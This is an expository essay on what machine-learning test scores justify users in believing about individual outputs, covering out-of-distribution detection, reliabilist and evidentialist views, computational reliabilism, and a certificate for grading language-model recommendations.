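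Jafarzadeh and colleagues also had to decide which categories were unfamiliar. Earlier studies had counted 360 categories in an older version of ImageNet as new to classifiers trained on the later version. Jafarzadeh and colleagues found that only 166 were new, because many of the others were renamed or overlapping categories, such as "ax" and "hatchet". The earlier studies would therefore have counted it as an error if a detector accepted a hatchet as familiar, even though the classifier had been trained on such objects.

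### When can a detector be learned?

Detecting unfamiliar cases is harder than ordinary classification because nobody can supply examples of everything unfamiliar. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that a learner trained only on labelled familiar data can't, in general, approach the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar data it might later meet.

The main obstacle to detecting unfamiliar cases is that they can overlap with the training data. Suppose a classifier is trained on family albums that contain a few blurred photographs, and it must reject images from some other source. If the other source produces mostly blurred images, the best policy may be to reject blurred images. If it produces only sharp images of furniture, the best policy is to accept blurred images. The training albums are the same in both situations, so no learning algorithm is guaranteed to choose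 the best policy in both.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection can fail because the functions available to the learner may be too limited to separate them. Fang and colleagues also identified conditions under which detection is learnable. One set requires finitely many possible inputs, no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar ones, and a sufficiently rich class of functions for the learner to choose from. The negative results, like the earlier impossibility theorems, concern the worst case, but they mean that success on one collection of unfamiliar images does not guarantee success on another.

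### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would be a poor detector of errors. Suppose a camera takes 1,000 images, of which 900 are of familiar kinds, and the classifier does somewhat worse on the rest:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 855 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar image | 70 | 30 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would flag all 100 unfamiliar images, but 70 of the flagged outputs would be right, and it would miss 45 of the 75 errors. Detecting unfamiliarity also detects errors when the correct answer isn't among the available labels, as when the breed classifier is shown a cat. Tests of detectors often use new categories like this, so a high score is weak evidence that a detector will catch errors on images of ordinary dogs in poor light.

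The work on images in Du's dissertation mostly concerns unfamiliar objects. A later chapter uses a language model's unlabelled answers to detect hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact and can occur even in reply to ordinary questions.

A method that accurately estimates performance on a group of cases may not be able to identify individual errors either. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found almost no relationship between how well their method estimated a benchmark's overall accuracy and how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a method gives every answer an 80% chance of being right, and 80% are right, its estimate for the group is exact, but its scores don't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

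A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones on one set of problems may not do so on another. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro measured how often wrong answers had a higher average surprise per word fragment than right ones. The figure was 76% on olympiad problems but only 33% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Treating high surprise as a warning sign would therefore have tended to flag wrong answers on the olympiad problems, but mostly right answers on GSM8K.

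## What test results entitle a user to believe about one output

Even with these estimates and alarms, the user can't be certain whether the unseen image contains a dog. The user has the output "dog", a test report with a score of 95%, and perhaps a few facts about the image. What the user can justifiably believe from this depends partly on whether justification comes from the classifier's reliability or from the user's evidence of that reliability, because either can exist without the other.

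Suppose Ada believes the output of a classifier that is right on 95% of images like hers, but she has never seen a test report and chose the classifier's app for its icon. Ben believes the output of a classifier that does no better than chance, because he has read a detailed and convincing test report that someone forged. A simple externalist will say that Ada is justified and Ben is not, while an evidentialist will say the opposite.

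*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) applies the externalist view to machine learning. It borrows the philosopher Richard Feldman's example of a novice and an expert birdwatcher who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert is justified, even though she can't explain exactly how she recognises the bird. The paper compares a well-trained bird classifier to the expert. But the expert can tell people that she is an expert, which is evidence of her reliability. Ada has no such evidence, so her case separates the two views better.

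The disagreement matters less to someone choosing a classifier, such as a hospital buying a model for its doctors. On either view, the hospital needs a justified belief about the model's reliability, and even a reliabilist will want this belief to come from a reliable method, such as competent testing. Picking an app by its icon is not a reliable method, so Ada may be justified in believing that her image contains a dog but not in believing that her classifier is reliable. The externalists' critics think that she also needs a justified belief about the classifier's reliability.

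### From 95% on the test to one output

A user who relies on the test report is making an inference like this:

1. The classifier got 95% of the test images right, and there were enough of them for this to be close to its accuracy on the distribution they came from.
2. A correct answer on the test is a correct answer to the user's question.
3. The user's image comes from the same distribution as the test images.
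4. Nothing the user knows about the image puts it in a group on which the classifier does worse.
5. So the output is about 95% likely to be right.

The premise about sample size involves a step from a frequency to a single case. Grote and colleagues point out that a guarantee like Hoeffding's holds only before the developers draw the test images. Once drawn, the set may be unrepresentative, and the guarantee no longer protects against that. Someone who reasons from "95% of test sets give a score within the margin" to "this score is probably within the margin" is taking that step. It is reasonable unless they know something that sets this test apart, for example that the developers ran twenty tests and published the best.

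A test can measure the wrong thing, as a pneumonia model shows. Durán's *Beyond transparency* discusses a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues in which patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk from pneumonia. This was statistically accurate, but the patients had not all received the same care. A doctor who wants to know who would be in danger without special treatment is asking a different question from the one the model was scored on, so a better score would not help.

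The premise about what the user knows often fails, because the user always knows the output, which isn't reflected in the overall score. If half the images contain a dog and the classifier is equally accurate on images with and without dogs, 95% of its "dog" outputs are right, but only 16% were right on the camera that rarely photographed a dog. Under the narrowest-class rule, a user who also knows that the photograph was taken at night should use the success rate for night photographs, but again there may be too few test cases to estimate it.

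New information can therefore undermine the inference even if the user made no mistake. On an evidentialist view, a user who learns that an image is a night photograph had good reason to be 95% confident before learning this. A reliabilist who evaluates the classifier over night photographs will say that only 70% confidence was ever justified.

A test result can justify believing each of many outputs without justifying the belief that all of them are correct. If twenty outputs each have a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 36%.

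### From a benchmark score to a claim about use

Educational testers face a similar problem when they use an exam score to draw conclusions about a student's ability. They have developed validity theory, which asks what has to be true for a conclusion to follow from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to machine learning. They write the general form as

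M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the intended conclusion. They describe five kinds of inference and give sufficient conditions for each:

| Inference | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would score about the same on further cases of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, fairly sampled and numerous enough |
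| Extrapolation | The score carries over to other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and distributions, and the score is informative about other measures of success |
| Conceptualization | The score describes the task in general, such as image classification | The problem, data and measure of success represent that task well |
| Predictability | The best score so far is about the best anyone could get | The models are varied, the data plentiful and the relevant features measured |
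| Decision | People should use a given rule for acting on the score | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful wider effects |

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare these steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step may be enough to block the conclusion. When the evidence for an assumption is weak, they recommend narrowing the conclusion until the evidence supports it.

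For ImageNet, they conclude that claims about rankings are much better supported than claims about absolute accuracy. In 2019, for example, Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks and found that the models ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet. The ranking may be all a developer needs to choose between two models. But a user who wants to know how confident to be in one output needs the absolute success rate, which can drop sharply on new data, as it did on the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

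The best-known ImageNet scores measure how often the right label was among a model's five guesses, but most users want to know how often its top guess is right. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct. Two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would count as an error, even if the dog was sitting in a street next to a mailbox. The reported error rate had fallen to 3.57% by 2015, but someone whose app displays only the top guess should expect more errors than that.

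None of the five inferences reaches a conclusion about a single output, so a user still needs the premise that nothing known about the case sets it apart. A sociological competition that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss shows why. In 2017, 160 teams used survey data on more than 4,200 American families to predict outcomes such as teenagers' school grades. The best score for grades was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on those whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. A teacher who knew about this support would have had a reason to doubt the prediction, regardless of the model's average score.

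### Computational reliabilism

Durán has developed computational reliabilism, mentioned at the start, into an account of what counts as evidence of an algorithm's reliability. He calls such evidence "reliability indicators". Grote and colleagues list four from earlier versions of the theory:

- **Verification and validation:** formal checks of the program and tests of its performance.
- **Robustness analysis:** tests under varied conditions.
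- **Record of use:** a history of successful and unsuccessful applications.
- **Expert knowledge:** whether the model deserves the trust of people who know the field.

Durán now sorts a longer list of reliability indicators into technical performance, scientific practice and social assessment, which includes debate and attempts to replicate results. He thinks no indicator guarantees reliability and that each one's importance depends on context. For instance, he reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology gave accurate results for cancer patients in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgments. He suggests that some algorithms are reliable only locally.

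Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" (people who had been convicted or were wanted) from everyone else. Its AUROC was 0.954, which Durán describes as classifying about 95% of faces correctly, although AUROC does not measure the share of correct classifications. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting. Durán argues that, however accurate the network was, they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because its categories had no connection with established knowledge about crime.

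That verdict is plausible, but one can reach it by considering only success rates. About 40% of the photographs showed "criminals". Even if the network really classified 95% of each group correctly, most of its "criminal" outputs would be wrong in a population with very few members of that group, just as most "dog" outputs were wrong on the camera that rarely recorded a dog. The label also fits the question poorly, since people can commit crimes without being convicted or wanted. The example therefore shows that a high test score is not enough, but it doesn't show that a high success rate on the relevant cases would be insufficient.

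Durán's accounts of what the indicators do are also in some tension. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that gives true outputs most of the time, and says that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if such an algorithm produced it. By that definition Ada is justified, and indicators are just evidence that she is. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, an unpublished manuscript by Durán, instead says that people are justified when they have identified the appropriate indicators. Ada has identified none, so by that standard she is not justified. The manuscript's version gives better practical guidance, but it is closer to the internalist views that computational reliabilism was meant to replace.

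Grote and colleagues object that a record of use and the trust of experts are informative only if the people using the model already have sound standards for judging it. Machine learning is disrupting those standards in medicine, science and criminal justice. For example, people disagree about how much weight judges should give to algorithmic risk estimates, so many judges' acceptance of an estimate is little evidence that it deserves acceptance. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding of models' epistemic standing that it is meant to provide.

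Durán concedes that indicators can conflict and go out of date, and that he has no complete account of how to weigh them. He thinks such a provisional judgment may be the best that people with limited knowledge can make. His later article, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), describes Grote and colleagues' survey as mainly about methods for building reliable systems, whereas his own subject is when people should maintain or give up their belief in a system's reliability. These replies make the theory more modest, but they don't remove the circularity. A better remedy is to give the most weight to indicators that don't depend on users' opinions of the model, such as a test on labelled cases from the hospital or court that will use it.

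### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose a face-matching program used by the police identifies suspects correctly in thousands of cases and then makes one egregious mistake. Its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys thought such an error could be reason enough to stop calling it reliable.

Durán replies that these errors occur when a reliability indicator is missing, inadequate or wrong. One of his examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket. The software had to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, but the value was above 32,767, the largest number such an integer can hold. Formal verification would have caught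 the problem, so in Durán's terms an indicator was missing.

The example also suggests why one error can matter more than its effect on the average. The software's good record came from flights on which the value stayed within range. The failure showed that the software would fail on every flight with a higher horizontal velocity. An error like this is a reason to be much less confident about similar cases, but almost no reason to be less confident about others. When a serious error has no identifiable cause, its seriousness is a reason to demand more evidence before acting, but the error doesn't make the next output much less likely to be right.

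### Moral justification

Smart and colleagues accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output, but argue that it can't morally justify using the output to decide how to treat someone. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Even if the score is right about the rearrest rate among 10,000 prisoners, it doesn't explain why a particular person would be rearrested. Someone who gets a longer sentence because of the score can't present extenuating circumstances to the program or hold it responsible. Smart and colleagues therefore think such systems need a "moral wrapper" of human procedures that let people challenge decisions and that make someone accountable for them.

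Computational reliabilism can partly accommodate this concern, because its social indicators include whether an algorithm realises its intended values. But a debate among experts about whether to accept COMPAS would not give any particular prisoner a hearing.

A right of appeal can also improve the beliefs behind a decision. Suppose the program's data don't show that a prisoner has since become seriously ill and can barely walk. If the appeal reveals this, the judge learns that the prisoner belongs to a group with a different risk. But Smart and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such improvements, because a prisoner may deserve a hearing even if hearings rarely change the estimate.

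### What an alarm does to a belief

Suppose the user's app also flags unfamiliar images, and it flags this one. Epistemologists use the term "defeater" for evidence that removes the justification for a belief. Some defeaters are evidence that the belief is false, such as a neighbour's assurance that there was no dog. Others only weaken the connection between the evidence and the belief, as when someone learns that the thermometer they have just read was lying in the sun. An out-of-distribution alarm is of the second kind, because it gives the user a reason to doubt that the test score applies to the image but isn't evidence that the image contains no dog.

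How strong a reason depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose 2% of images are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 60% of those and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 120 | 80 |
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 |

Of the 610 flagged images, 120 are unfamiliar, so a flagged image has about a 20% chance of being unfamiliar. That is ten times the chance before the alarm, but four in five alarms are still false.

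Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of familiar images and 70% of unfamiliar ones, whether or not the detector flags them. Its success rate is then 94.5% for all images and 90% for flagged ones. A drop of 4.5 points may not be enough to defeat the belief. If the classifier gets every unfamiliar image wrong, as it would if none of its labels fitted them, the rate for flagged images is 76%. Confidence should also fall further if the false alarms tend to be for blurred or dark images, which the classifier often gets wrong even though they are familiar.

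The same alarm is much more serious if a company has just installed infrared cameras and 30% of the images are unfamiliar. About 84% of flagged images are then unfamiliar, and because the classifier's success rate on unfamiliar images is only 70%, it classifies 74% of flagged images correctly. So a user needs to know roughly how common unfamiliar images are to interpret an alarm. The 60% detection rate also depends on which unfamiliar images the developers used to measure it.

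A false alarm can also defeat a belief. Suppose a raindrop on the lens triggers the detector, although the classifier is perfectly reliable for images with raindrops. A user who knows about the alarm but can't tell what caused it seems to lose the justification for believing the output. Simple reliabilism implies that the justification remains, because the classifier is as reliable as before, and this is one reason why many reliabilists add a condition about contrary evidence. If the user then learns about the raindrop and knows that the classifier is reliable for such images, the original justification returns.

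### The reliance certificate

People often ask language models for recommendations that nobody can easily check, such as which of two business plans to choose. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose grading such a recommendation by how far it stays the same when the question is changed. They take "warrant" from Plantinga but use it more loosely, to mean the range of contexts in which a recommendation has support. They apply it even where no answer is objectively correct.

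Their "reliance certificate" records the results of four tiers of tests. Suppose the original question is about managers:

| Tier | Change to the question | Grade if the first reversal occurs here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, but the model answers it ten more times | No warrant |
| 1 | Different wording, such as swapping the options or asking which is worse instead of better | No warrant |
| 2 | A narrower context, such as human-resources managers | Conditional warrant |
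| 3 | A broader or related context, such as all employees | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that never reverses gets the highest grade, strong warrant. A reversal in the narrower or broader contexts may point to a detail that the user should settle before acting, and doesn't necessarily mean the original recommendation was bad.

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 two-option questions covering 22 topics, with seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family. The weakest Llama model got "no warrant" on 81 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol got it on 25. The grades measured something different from the models' stated confidence. Two models were 100% confident in their answers on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but those answers failed the first two tiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident in its answer on whether Spanish or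 Russian is more useful to learn, and that answer passed all four tiers.

The researchers also wrote or collected 40 questions in ten sets of four, with one question in each set intended for each grade. Subject experts wrote half the sets and reviewed the rest. For each of the six models, the average grade never fell as the intended grade rose, and the upward trend was statistically significant for all but GPT-4.1 nano, which got "no warrant" on 36 of the 40 questions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with grades scored from 0 to 3, the averages were 0.3, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0. But the grade exactly matched the intended one on only 30% to 60% of questions, depending on the model.

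The tests are strict about repeats and lenient about contexts. One reversal in ten repeats is enough for "no warrant", and a model that gives the same answer 95% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one. The certificate includes only eight narrower contexts. If a recommendation would reverse in 10% of such contexts, there is a 43% chance that eight chosen at random would include no reversal. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that incomplete coverage can only make the grade too high.

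### Can persistence stand in for truth?

The certificate resembles a test of safety because both concern nearby cases, but safety requires a belief to be true in those cases, while the certificate requires only that the recommendation stay the same. Vardi and Sedoc recognise that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for everything it recommends. A model with a fixed bias towards famous universities might recommend the same job candidate however the user described the vacancy.

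Passing every test is evidence that a recommendation is correct only if correct recommendations pass more often than incorrect ones. Suppose 70% of a model's recommendations are correct, and 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones pass every test. A recommendation that passes is then 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.09) = 86% likely to be correct. If 80% of the incorrect ones also pass, the probability stays at 70%. Someone has to measure these rates on questions with known answers, and the user's question has to be similar to those questions in the relevant ways.

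The 40 questions provide some evidence of this kind. Experts had identified the better option in advance for the 30 questions intended to have at least conditional warrant. Every model recommendation on these 30 that was graded above "no warrant" matched the experts' choice. This is encouraging, but it covers only questions on which experts could name a better option. On other questions, such as the financial ones described earlier, a model can be wrong under every variation of the prompt.

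Vardi and Sedoc also had about 21 people answer each of the 100 questions, and found that people tended to agree more on questions where the models' grades were higher. The correlation was significant for six of the seven models. But people can agree on a mistake or disagree about something with a clear answer. The participants split roughly 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. So this correlation doesn't show that persistent recommendations are correct.

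Testing a recommendation is more useful for finding reasons to doubt it than for confirming it. If swapping the order of two options reverses the model's answer, the original answer gave the user little reason to prefer either one. If the answer stays the same, the user has ruled out one kind of error but still needs independent evidence that the model judges such questions well.

### How people rely on models

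Good evidence about an output helps only if people respond to it sensibly. In the house-price experiment mentioned earlier (Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin, 2021), people who didn't know how such models work relied on the model more for the kinds of house it had not been trained on, possibly because they felt less sure of their own judgment about those houses.

This pattern can be worse than ignoring the model. Suppose half the houses are of familiar kinds, for which the model's estimate is acceptably close 90% of the time and a person's 80%. For the other half, the figures are 50% and 70%. Someone who always follows the model gets 70% of the estimates right, and someone who never does gets 75%. Following it only for the familiar kinds gives 80%, and following it only for the unfamiliar kinds gives 65%.

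Other experiments have found both too little and too much trust in algorithms. Vardi and Sedoc cite a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people avoided algorithms after seeing them make errors, and a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, in which people preferred algorithmic advice to human advice. All three experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots, so people may behave differently now. But the results suggest that under distribution shift, people may abandon a good model after seeing it make one mistake, or keep trusting a bad one because they can't see its mistakes.

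Researchers usually measure appropriate reliance by checking whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, which requires knowing the right answers. Vardi and Sedoc designed their certificate for cases where the right answers are unknown, and they leave to future research whether people who see the grades make better decisions.
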